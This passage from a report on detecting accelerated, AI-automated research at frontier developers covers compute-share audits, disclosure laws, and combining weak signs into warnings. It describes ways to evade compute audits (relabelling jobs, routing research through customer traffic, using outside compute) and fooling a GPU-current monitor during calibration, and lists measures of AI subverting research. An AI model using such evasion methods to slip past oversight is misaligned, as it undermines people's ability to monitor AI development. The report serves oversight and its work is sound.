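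Official thresholds have the same weakness. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger it stands for. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the usual measures of automation, such as the share of code that AI writes, emphasize quantity over quality and are saturated or soon will be. A company could raise or lower several of these measures without changing the pace of its research.

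Frequent measurement helps, as the daily monitoring sites show, but it costs more. A daily site costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one that measures every sixth day. Anthropic's figure for AI-driven work covers only one week in July, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the year, even if the company didn't pick that week to mislead.

This sort of behaviour would be much harder to detect at an AI developer than in air pollution. Zou could find a 1.6% difference because about 600 sites followed the six-day schedule. Even with that much data, it is difficult to blame anyone in particular. Oil & Gas Watch describes a September 2025 report that found worse air at many sites when their monitors were off, but no evidence of malicious behaviour at any specific site. There are only three leading AI developers, and outsiders have about two years of useful data on them.

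### Reasons to exaggerate

The main argument against worrying about concealment is that AI developers like to boast about automation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". OpenAI set public dates for its automated researchers and then announced that it had met the first one. Such claims attract investors and recruits, and help sell coding agents to other companies.

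Researchers told Field and colleagues that a culture of boasting and insider leaks would make advanced systems hard to keep secret. The more sceptical researchers said leading companies have an incentive to over-promise because they answer to investors rather than academic reviewers.

Overstatement is probably at least as common as hiding, but the two tend to affect different figures. A company gains from high figures for activity, such as code written or hours worked by agents, because they make its product look useful. It has more reason to give a low figure for the overall speed of its research, because a high one could trigger its own safety rules or new regulation. Anthropic's figures in 2026 fit this pattern. It publicized an eightfold rise in code and left out of its public report how close its estimate of the overall speedup was to a factor of two. But it also said the eightfold figure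 overstated the productivity gain, which a company that only wanted to boast would not have done.

Boasting makes real acceleration harder to spot, because people learn to ignore the claims. Suppose 90% of developers whose research is accelerating boast about automation, and so do 70% of the others. A boast then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. An admission that hurts the company is rarer and more informative. If 30% of accelerating developers warn that they are close to a safety threshold, compared with 10% of the others, the ratio is 3. These percentages are invented, but they show why Anthropic's warning in its share filing deserves more weight than a statement about how much code Claude writes.

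### Records that would be hard to falsify together

North Korea's declaration failed because a reactor's fuel history is physically linked to its plutonium and waste, so North Korea could not convincingly change one figure without changing the others. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is the link between the chips it rents or buys, the electricity they use, and the service it sells.

Different organizations hold those records, so a developer that understated its computing power would need its chip suppliers, landlords and utilities to give matching false figures. These companies have no particular reason to protect the developer's secrets, and many have their own auditors and shareholders. SpaceX, for example, disclosed Anthropic's rental of Colossus because it wanted to sell its own shares. A mismatch between a developer's stated compute and these outside records would be the hardest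 sign to prevent. By contrast, a company controls its own job advertisements, papers and automation metrics, so agreement among them is weak evidence.

Comparing the records would still give only a rough answer. Suppose suppliers' and utilities' records put a developer's compute at 100 units, give or take 10, and outsiders estimate that customers use 40, give or take 8. If the errors are independent, the rest is

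60 ± √(10² + 8²) ≈ 60 ± 13

A developer could move 10 units from customers to research and the remainder would still be within that range. Outsiders would also have to know which buildings the developer uses. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

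Even matching records could expose a developer only if it lied about how much compute it had. A developer could avoid detection by reporting the total truthfully without disclosing its agents.

The best independent evidence of what agents can do comes from the logs of organizations they break into. Hugging Face had its own record of the July attack, and OpenAI could not edit that record. A developer also can't arrange in advance for such a log to match its public statements, but outsiders get these logs only when something goes wrong.

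If a developer's stated compute did not match its suppliers' and utilities' records, and the developer could not explain why, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 2 in favor of its research accelerating would be reasonable. The mismatch would be much stronger evidence that the statement was wrong, but the developer might have understated its compute for other reasons, such as to get better prices from suppliers or to protect a customer who wanted secrecy.

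## What published compute shares and outside audits would add

Suppliers and utilities can confirm how much computing power a developer has, but only the developer knows what each chip is working on. Some of the most useful facts leave almost no trace outside the company. They include how research compute is split between agents and experiments, which decisions AI makes, what agents may do without asking anyone, and how much compute an unreleased model needed.

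The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that inferring automation from indirect signals would be "far less reliable" than monitoring it inside companies. This is a judgment, but it fits what happened in 2026, when most outside estimates for Anthropic were well below METR's. The report also explains that a company may not want to be the only one to disclose because it fears competitors, regulators and damage to its reputation.

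### Fourteen measures and who could supply them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes fourteen measures and rates how sensitive each would be to disclose. The second column below follows the paper's recommendations where it names someone to supply the figure. The other entries in that column are this report's judgment.

| Measure | Who could supply it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
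| AI's scores on research tasks | Outsiders for released models, companies for the rest | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Outsiders or companies | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches planted sabotage | Companies | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Outsiders for released models, companies for the rest | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Outsiders roughly, companies precisely | Low to moderate |
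| Staff surveys on productivity | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Companies, confidentially to governments | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with software that outsiders write | Low to moderate |
| Defects found in AI's work | Companies | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies, confidentially to governments | Moderate to high |
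| Number and seniority of researchers | Outsiders roughly, companies precisely | Moderate to high |
| How compute is divided | Outsiders roughly, companies confidentially to governments | High |
| Computers' share of research spending | Companies, confidentially to governments | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | Companies | Moderate to high |

The measure of high-stakes decisions would fill the largest gap in the public evidence by showing whether AI chooses the experiments. Each time a company launched a large training run or moved compute between teams, staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

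*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, focuses on models rather than the research organization. It asks companies to disclose the capabilities, uses, safety mitigations, and governance of any model they use internally. These disclosures would cover unreleased models, which the measures of staff and spending miss. Chan and colleagues' measures are more useful for judging whether research as a whole has changed.

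Many of the fourteen measures record automation that has already happened, so their results could come too late to act on. Chan and colleagues also warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, and they want independent groups to corroborate the figures.

### From a job log to a published share

Dean and Larsen described in November 2026 how that could work for compute. They aim to slow AI development, but outsiders could use the same records to look for automated research.

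First, the company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. The entry for a research job also lists its code and data, the agent that launched it, and any agents or jobs it launched in turn. No outside record contains anything like these details, which would let an auditor follow a chain from a researcher to an agent to, say, fifty experiments that the agent started.

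Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. Suppose it spends 1,000 hours serving customers on old chips and 1,000 hours doing research on new ones that are 2.5 times as powerful. Research takes half the hours but 71% of the computing. Because the conversion can change the result this much, Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios. AI classifiers and people then decide which jobs count as "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also helps safety.

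The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. If the audit took a week, outsiders would learn of a change within about 21 days, compared with 131 for a quarterly report with a 40-day deadline. In Forethought's faster example, the first doubling of software capacity takes a month, so outsiders would learn of the change before that doubling finished. The reports would still be too slow for the later doublings, which take 12 days or less.

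Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to confirm both that the visible chips are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't secretly using others.

To help detect automation, the published version would need a separate line for compute used by AI agents. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure combines agents and experiments under capabilities research, although the underlying log would separate them. Anthropic's July figure for AI-driven work, about 12% of research compute, is closer to what that line would show.

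If audited reports showed the agents' share of compute doubling in two months while customers' share held steady, outsiders could be nearly certain that agents were doing more of the work. They would be less certain that research was going faster, as Google DeepMind's experience with AI-written code suggests. A likelihood ratio between 2 and 3 for acceleration seems reasonable, though no company has yet published a series long enough to test it.

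### How far an audit could be trusted

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version would withstand strong pressure to misreport. That pressure would come from their proposed use for it, a cap on capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A company like the one in their example, which spends 64% of its compute on such research, would have to move about half its chips to other work or relabel the research. The same report would be more trustworthy if it weren't used to enforce a cap.

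Relabelling is one of the two attacks that worry them most. As a check, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fraction f of the compute in that category is mislabelled, then

chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − f)^30

If a tenth of the projects are mislabelled, the check has a 96% chance of sampling at least one of them. If 2% are mislabelled, the chance is 45% for a single report and 91% over four consecutive reports. Someone would still have to recognize the mislabelled project from its description. The check also covers only 4% of the compute in Dean and Larsen's example, while serving customers uses 19%.

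A company may be able to hide automated research more easily in customer traffic. Lifland points out that it could do the research through a model it offers to the public and then bring the results back inside. The agents doing this research would look like customers in the log. The auditor could read their transcripts, unless the company had promised the account holder not to keep any.

The other attack is to use outside compute, which never enters the company's log. A developer could, for example, pay to use a rival's model for some of its own research. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly deny both practices. An executive who wanted to deceive people would then have to make a specific false statement instead of leaving something out.

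Dean and Larsen estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. Nobody has tried this at a real company, and their summary of the proposal says they are "not very confident in any given detail". If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, the audit would be much more accurate than the earlier calculation from suppliers' and utilities' records, which had an error of 13 points. Auditors could then detect a developer that moved 10% of its compute from customers to research.

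Published compute shares and outside audits might still miss the work of AI agents. If a company used 64% of its compute for research, and AI-driven work took 12% of that, the AI-driven work would account for about 8% of the company's total compute. An error of 6 percentage points could hide most of it.

Sensors could give auditors a record that doesn't depend on the company's log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that a GPU drew while idle, training and running inference. He fitted a model to the current from permitted work (idling and inference) and used it to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of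 three seconds.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would have to watch a sample or wait for several alarms together. More seriously, an operator who secretly trains a model during the initial recording can cause the monitor to classify training as normal, so an inspector would have to supervise that recording. Like other power meters, the monitor couldn't distinguish research agents from customer service.

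The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that people can verify now or soon. That seems right for the amount and for the split between training and inference, but verifying the split between customers and research agents still depends on logs that the company writes.

### What the law requires

The main American law in force is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. As Chan and colleagues note, it requires each large frontier developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It doesn't have to report how it divides its compute or how fast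 its research is progressing.

SB 53 counts a model as "frontier" only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief science officer says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Better algorithms therefore narrow the law's coverage as they speed up research.

Dean and Larsen propose putting compute disclosures in the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving them as soon as possible to financial filings or a law with larger penalties. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

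*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* also lists New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the emerging rules that call for private periodic reports. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. Private reports could help officials a great deal while giving the public no information.

AISI published its primer on automated research on November 30, 2026, partly to explain what evidence would help governments and the public track it. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and test safeguards. But Britain relies on companies' cooperation, because AISI has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In October, the institute wrote that it was "not seeking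 to mandate requirements" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

Companies have mostly offered voluntary transparency. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, quotes Sam Altman saying that OpenAI wants "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". That promise covers only OpenAI's own conduct, not which figures the law should require every developer to publish. Ritchie suggests starting with the compute used to train each model. Publishing it could let outsiders detect a doubling in the pace of software progress in about three months instead of seven.

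Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, sets out a plan to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. But METR's assessment that autumn did not include the planned check of compute allocation.

### Secrecy, unclear definitions and cost

Trade secrecy is a serious objection to publishing compute figures, because rivals can learn from them how many resources a company has and how productively it uses them. Even a percentage can reveal a lot when combined with other documents. If July's 12% applied to the roughly $6.5 billion of compute that Anthropic didn't spend on serving customers in the first half of 2026, a rival could estimate that AI-driven research had cost the company nearly $800 million in six months.

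Chan and colleagues suggest reporting such figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would give companies little protection when only three developers lead the field, since each could subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two. Confidential reports to a government or auditor are more promising. Lifland considers public release desirable but less essential than verification. With confidential reports, the public would have to trust the auditor's summary, as it already does with METR's redacted report.

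Unclear definitions are harder to deal with, because a tool that helps researchers find errors in a model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, but they reject counting all of a company's work. They say that rule would be simple and hard to cheat, but would leave companies no room to spend more on safety or on public access to their models.

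That is a sensible rule for a cap, and it does little harm to detection. If a company consistently overcounts by 5%, outsiders can still see the share rise. Changing the definition halfway through the year would mislead them, so an auditor should recalculate the old figures whenever the definition changes.

Westover and Sheffield also make the riskier assumption that work using little compute is negligible. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of compute in their April project on supervising stronger models. If important discoveries can come from projects that small, research could accelerate with hardly any change in the published compute shares.

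A shared list of tasks would help with the measures that don't depend on compute. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 4 AI "leads", completing most of a task while a person supervises. Anthropic also uses "leads" for its 26% figure, but outsiders can't compare companies until all of the companies apply one definition. Epoch calls its ratings subjective and notes that future AI may do research in ways that a list of human tasks wouldn't cover.

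Cost is the weakest of the three objections, at least for compute. Chan and colleagues expect that companies already track compute meticulously to control spending and plan their infrastructure. An audit with 50 full-time specialists, twenty times the staff METR had at Anthropic, would cost $25 million a year at $500,000 each. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Some of the other measures would take more effort, especially tracing defects in AI's work after the fact. Security may be the larger expense, because a database of every experiment a company runs would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

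## Combining weak signs into an early warning

Until developers publish audited compute shares, outsiders must rely on mostly weak signs. Several weak signs can add up to a strong warning if they have separate causes and arrive in time. Chan and colleagues expect their fourteen measures to work best together, because none tracks automation perfectly and each can make up for another's weaknesses.

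### The signs side by side

In this table, the likelihood ratios and the difficulty of hiding each sign are judgments. Most of the delays come from dated cases in 2025 and 2026, or from calculations based on them.

| Sign | Direction if automation speeds up research | Likelihood ratio (judgment) | Delay | Main innocent explanation | Cost of hiding (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower service or tighter limits | Service gets worse | 1–1.5 | Hours to days | A rush of customers | High |
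| Worse service with flat traffic and no launch | Service gets worse | 2–3 | Days to weeks | An ordinary training run | High |
| A site's daily power rhythm | Fades | 1.2–1.5 | 1–2 weeks, with utility data | Discounted overnight processing | Low |
| Large funding round or chip order | Up | 1–1.1 | Days to months | Ordinary growth | Very high |
| Compute spending compared with revenue | Up | About 1.5 | Several quarters | Higher chip prices | Very high |
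| Warning of acceleration in a share filing | Appears | 2–3 | Unknown | Cautious lawyers | High |
| Total headcount | Up or down | About 1 | Weeks to months | Ordinary growth or cuts | Low |
| Junior share of technical staff | Down | 1.1–1.3 | Days to months | Coding agents that any company can buy | Low |
| Research hiring while research compute grows | Stops | 2–3 | Months | A reorganization | Low |
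| Total papers | Up or down | 1–1.1 | Up to a year | Commercial secrecy | Very low |
| Papers on one important subject | Stop | 1.5–2 | 3–11 months | A discovery made by people | Very low |
| Frequency of releases | Up or down | 1–1.1 | None | A race with a rival | Low |
| Reported gap between internal and public models | Widens | 1.2–1.5 | Unknown | Longer safety testing | High, in lost sales |
| Capability gains that compute can't explain | Up | 2–3 | About 7 months for a doubling | A new training method | High, in lost sales |
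| Incident that reveals an unreleased model | More likely | 1.1–1.2 | 5–85 days | Routine safety testing | High |
| Famous problem solved by an unreleased model | More likely | 1.5–2 | 3 days or more | People built the model unaided | Low |
| Mismatch between stated compute and outside records | Appears | 1.5–2 | Months | Bargaining with suppliers | Very high |

The quickest signs tend to be the least reliable. Slower service shows up within hours but is very weak evidence of automated research, whereas an unexplained gain in capability is stronger evidence but takes months to confirm.

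### Multiplying the evidence

To combine independent signs, an analyst multiplies the starting odds by each likelihood ratio in turn:

new odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that automation is greatly accelerating a developer's research, or odds of 1 to 19. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. The new odds are 32 to 19, a probability of about 63%.

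A starting probability of 5% would be too low for some acceleration at Anthropic, where METR has already found a doubling, but it is more reasonable for a greater acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot survey from August 2025, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) about a threefold acceleration. The survey defined this as a two-year period before 2029 with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computing and improvements in algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters, or about 6% and 2% a year if spread evenly over the period.

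Real signs are also weaker than the ones in the example. Suppose a developer tightens its usage limits, orders a lot of chips, hires fewer juniors, publishes less, releases models more often and has an incident with an unreleased model. If we take the middle of each range in the table, the six signs have a combined likelihood ratio of only 2, even if they are independent. That would raise a 5% estimate to less than 10%.

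An analyst should also count the signs that don't appear. If a sign appears in 40% of quarters when research is accelerating and 20% otherwise, its presence has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 20, or 2, and its absence has a ratio of 60 to 80, or 0.75. If two of five such signs appear and three don't, the combined ratio is 2² × 0.75³, or about 1.7, which raises the estimate from 5% to 8%. Someone who counted only the two positive signs would get 17%.

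### When one cause produces several signs

The multiplication works only if the signs are independent once the analyst has assumed that research is, or isn't, accelerating. A surge in demand breaks this condition because it can produce four signs by itself. When demand grows faster than the company's supply of chips, responses slow down and the company tightens its usage limits, then orders more chips and raises money to pay for them.

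Suppose a developer runs short of chips in 80% of quarters when automation is accelerating its research and in 40% of quarters otherwise, and that every shortage produces all four signs. Each sign has a ratio of 2, but the four together still only double the odds because any one of them predicts the other three. A fifth sign with a separate cause, such as a sudden silence on one research subject, would double the odds again. The five signs would then multiply the odds by 4 instead of 32, raising the estimate from 5% to about 17% instead of 63%.

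Real signs overlap less neatly than those in the example, but something similar happened at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Its rapid revenue growth alone could explain why it raised money, rented a rival's data center and hired quickly.

An observer can count how many separate innocent explanations the signs require. If a surge in demand explains all of them, together they deserve little more weight than one sign would. But if the surge explains only the worse service, and the observer also needs a legal review to explain the missing papers and a reorganization to explain the hiring freeze, all three must have happened at about the same time, which is much less likely.

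### False alarms

An early-warning system checks several companies again and again, so even a low error rate produces regular false alarms. If analysts check five developers every month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect

5 developers × 12 months × 5% = 3 false alarms a year

If each developer has a 5% chance of starting a dramatic acceleration in a given year, one real case will occur every four years on average. Even if the system never missed one, it would raise 12 false alarms for every real case.

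It would also often miss real acceleration when the signs are weak. A sign with a ratio of 2 that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months will appear in only 10% of months when research is accelerating, so analysts would wait ten months for it on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce false alarms to about one every 20 months, but it would raise the average wait for a true alarm to 50 months. Analysts would need better evidence to reduce both the false alarms and the wait.

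Watching more signs separately produces more false alarms. If analysts follow 15 independent signs, each with a 5% monthly false-alarm rate, there is a 54% chance each month of at least one false alarm at a given developer. Analysts should therefore set a threshold for the combined odds instead of reacting to each sign.

Waiting for a second month of evidence prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the months were independent, because a chip shortage can last for months and affect several developers at once. With independent months, two false alarms in a row would happen in only 0.25% of cases. If half of all false alarms instead continue into the next month, the two-month rule cuts three false alarms a year to about one and a half. The rule also delays every real warning by a month.

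The right threshold depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. If an unnecessary response costs C and a justified one saves B, responding is worthwhile when

probability of acceleration > C / (C + B)

Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct warning and C the harm of acting on a false one. Asking a company for more data does little harm. If B is ten times C, a 9% chance that the company is automating its research is enough to justify asking. Stopping a training run is expensive, and if B is only twice C, the threshold is 33%. A combined estimate of 17% would then justify asking for the data but not stopping the training.

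### How fast an explosion could outrun the evidence

A delay costs more when research is moving faster:

ordinary progress missed = delay × speed-up

At ten times the ordinary pace, a delay of four and a half months covers 45 months of ordinary progress. The table applies the same calculation to other delays, assuming the pace stays constant.

| Source of evidence | Delay | Missed at twice the pace | At three times | At ten times |
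|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited compute shares, if published every two weeks | 21 days | 1.4 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| An incident like the Medicare breach | 83 days | 5 months | 8 months | 27 months |
| Quarterly accounts | 4.5 months | 9 months | 14 months | 45 months |
| Silence on one research subject | 11 months | 22 months | 33 months | 110 months |

Capability gains are a partial exception, because a larger speedup can be detected sooner. If compute growth is uncertain by a factor of three, the excess progress becomes detectable after about seven months at twice the old pace, but after only 25 days at ten times the old pace. Waiting for a release and outside tests could still add three months. At the tenfold pace, the company could make more than three years of ordinary progress in the resulting delay of almost four months.

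Published estimates make such speeds plausible but far from certain. Forethought estimates that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. At ten times that pace, it would double every 18 days. Forethought argues that fully automated research could produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

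Those percentages partly depend on guesses about how efficient AI software could ever become. In the online discussion of the paper, the author says he interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, and calls the results especially speculative. He agrees with a critic that the uncertainty is much wider than the paper's simulation assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

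Other objections suggest slower progress. Experiment compute and training time set limits, and progress on a problem can also stall. Forethought reports a study of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the families had barely become more efficient at handling large datasets over several decades. AI software has improved much faster than that. A developer would also probably keep adding chips during an explosion, which would speed it up.

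The uncertainty is a reason to prepare for several speeds. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking many imperfect indicators in real time, roughly as quantitative traders do, and agreeing in advance on what would trigger a reassessment. One trigger they propose is AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders would struggle to apply this trigger because they can't observe that share directly.

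### What intelligence agencies learned

Intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem for decades, because a country preparing a surprise attack also hides its intentions and gives innocent explanations for what others can see. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is one of the fullest accounts of this problem. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote the original version in the early 1970s as a classified textbook.

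From about 1948, American agencies compiled lists of steps that the Soviet Union might take before a war. They drew on logic, their knowledge of Soviet military doctrine, and Soviet behaviour in recent crises. For example, an army has to supply its troops and move them into position, whatever its leaders say in public. Even before a major war, a country may take only a fraction of the steps on a long list, and outsiders will see fewer still. Grabo therefore warns that nobody can produce a warning just by ticking items off.

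The agencies first sorted the steps by how long before an attack they were likely to happen, but later stopped. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since early May. In Hungary in 1956, Soviet forces made all their preparations in a few days. The timing could vary just as much among AI developers, so an observer shouldn't assume that a hiring freeze must come months before a jump in capability.

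Grabo's most useful tool was a chronology that listed every event by the date it happened instead of the date the report arrived. A similar chronology would help with AI. OpenAI's disclosures surged in the autumn of 2026, but many of the incidents happened in the early summer, before the company tightened its security.

Analysts tested whether multiplying likelihood ratios would have helped in past crises. They applied the method to the evidence available before Soviet missiles were discovered in Cuba in 1962. For mid-September, it gave odds of more than 3 to 1 against the missiles being there. By the end of the first week of October, a week before the discovery, the odds were even. The scattered reports from those three weeks therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of a little over 3, which was enough to justify looking harder but not to settle the question.

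For the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950, the method gave odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a major intervention by mid-November. Grabo thinks analysts who had studied all the evidence would have given odds as high as 5 to 1 at the time. But the agencies had no agreed estimate, and many people were convinced that China would stay out.

She also warns that such tests make the method look better than it is. People looking back may leave out irrelevant reports that confused analysts at the time. An analyst in a live crisis may also lower the ratios if the final odds feel uncomfortably high. An AI monitor could reduce that temptation by writing down the ratios before the evidence arrives.

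Some of the recorded failures had more to do with people than with evidence. American agencies had plenty of signs before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but never said firmly that it was probable. When Grabo asked a senior colleague why, he blamed the fear of being wrong. After the invasion, some of the people it had surprised most began to worry that the Soviet Union would also invade Romania, although there was almost no sign of a build-up on the Romanian border. A monitor of AI developers could easily make both mistakes, dismissing the signs before an explosion and then expecting more explosions on little evidence.

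Grabo also describes colleagues who offered a harmless explanation for every report and so destroyed a warning "thread by thread". Analysts watching AI developers could make the same mistake, because every sign in the table has a harmless explanation. To justify dismissing a warning, those explanations must be consistent with one another as well as with each sign.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against sorting warnings simply into successes and failures. For example, several outside forecasts for Anthropic in 2026 got the direction right but apparently underestimated the size. They would have helped someone decide whether to prepare, but misled them about how soon.

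### Same data, different conclusions

Even with complete internal data, people might not agree on a warning. In July 2025 CSET held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would unfold. Their report describes four of these ideas. The last column of the table shows how someone holding each idea would naturally interpret the same facts, that AI writes most of Anthropic's code while the company keeps hiring.

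| Expectation | What happens as AI does more research | Likely reading of Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each improvement speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way | An early stage, before AI can do the remaining work |
| Fizzle | Automation spreads, but it yields too little to keep progress compounding | Gains that will soon level off |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do set the overall pace | Coding was the easy part |
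| Expanding pie | People keep finding new work that AI can't yet do | Staff have moved on to that work |

All four readings fit the facts, so the facts can't show which one is right. In the report's example, someone who expects slow progress might point out that models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects fast progress would reply that better software tools will soon fix this. Each side can dismiss contrary evidence as a temporary exception. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

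METR's pilot survey shows how much the value of one piece of evidence can vary between forecasters. When they considered a future in which AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median rose from 20% to 20.5%, a ratio of about 1.03. The two medians ended up close together, but the evidence moved the superforecasters much more. These are rough figures from very small groups.

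Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it to happen by 2027. So outsiders should pay most attention to results that the rival views predict differently. For example, developers would probably keep hiring researchers if people kept finding new work that AI can't do, but would probably stop eventually if an explosion were under way.

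Hiring may change too late to give a warning, though. Toner and colleagues point out that a company could sideline its researchers before it changed whom it hires or fires. As an earlier sign, they suggest watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to setting strategy. Evidence about the most advanced skills may come only shortly before full automation, but the time between the earlier steps could give some idea of when AI will reach them.

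### Which combinations are most informative

The best combinations contain signs that rule out each other's innocent explanations. A capability gain alone, for example, isn't enough to show what caused it. When Claude Mythos Preview jumped above trend, Todd listed other possible causes besides automated research and a larger training run. Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period, or AI might have been learning general skills that help on many tests at once.

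If a company's total computing capacity grows quickly while its serving capacity stays flat, a surge of customers can't easily explain the growth. Outsiders would also need to check traffic, because more efficient serving could let the company handle more customers with the same number of chips. If the company's models also improve more than their training compute can explain, a larger training run becomes an unlikely explanation too. The main remaining alternative to automated research is that human researchers made good use of the extra chips.

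The joint ratios in this table are judgments. They are lower than the products of the separate ratios because the signs still overlap somewhat.

| Combination | Innocent explanation that remains | Joint ratio (judgment) | Estimate starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow service, chip orders, fundraising and fast hiring | A surge in demand | 1.5 | 7% | 27% |
| Flat serving, rising capacity and unexplained capability gains | People used the extra chips well | 4 | 17% | 50% |
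| Research hiring stops, research compute grows and capability gains go unexplained | A reorganization and a new method at the same time | 5 | 21% | 56% |
| Flat serving, rising capacity, unexplained capability gains and a warning in a share filing | People used the chips well, and lawyers were cautious | 8 | 30% | 67% |

We can try the last combination on Anthropic's record in 2026. Its serving costs had grown much more slowly than its compute spending, which might justify a ratio of 1.5. The best public models were still improving at about the old pace in September, without the expected capability gain, so that sign gets a ratio of perhaps 0.6. The company's warning in its share filing on November 2 gets a ratio of about 2.5.

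The three likelihood ratios multiply to 2.25, which would have raised a 20% estimate to 36%. That is a useful warning, but it would have come only three days before METR published its assessment and more than three months after July 15, when METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold in its own safety policy.
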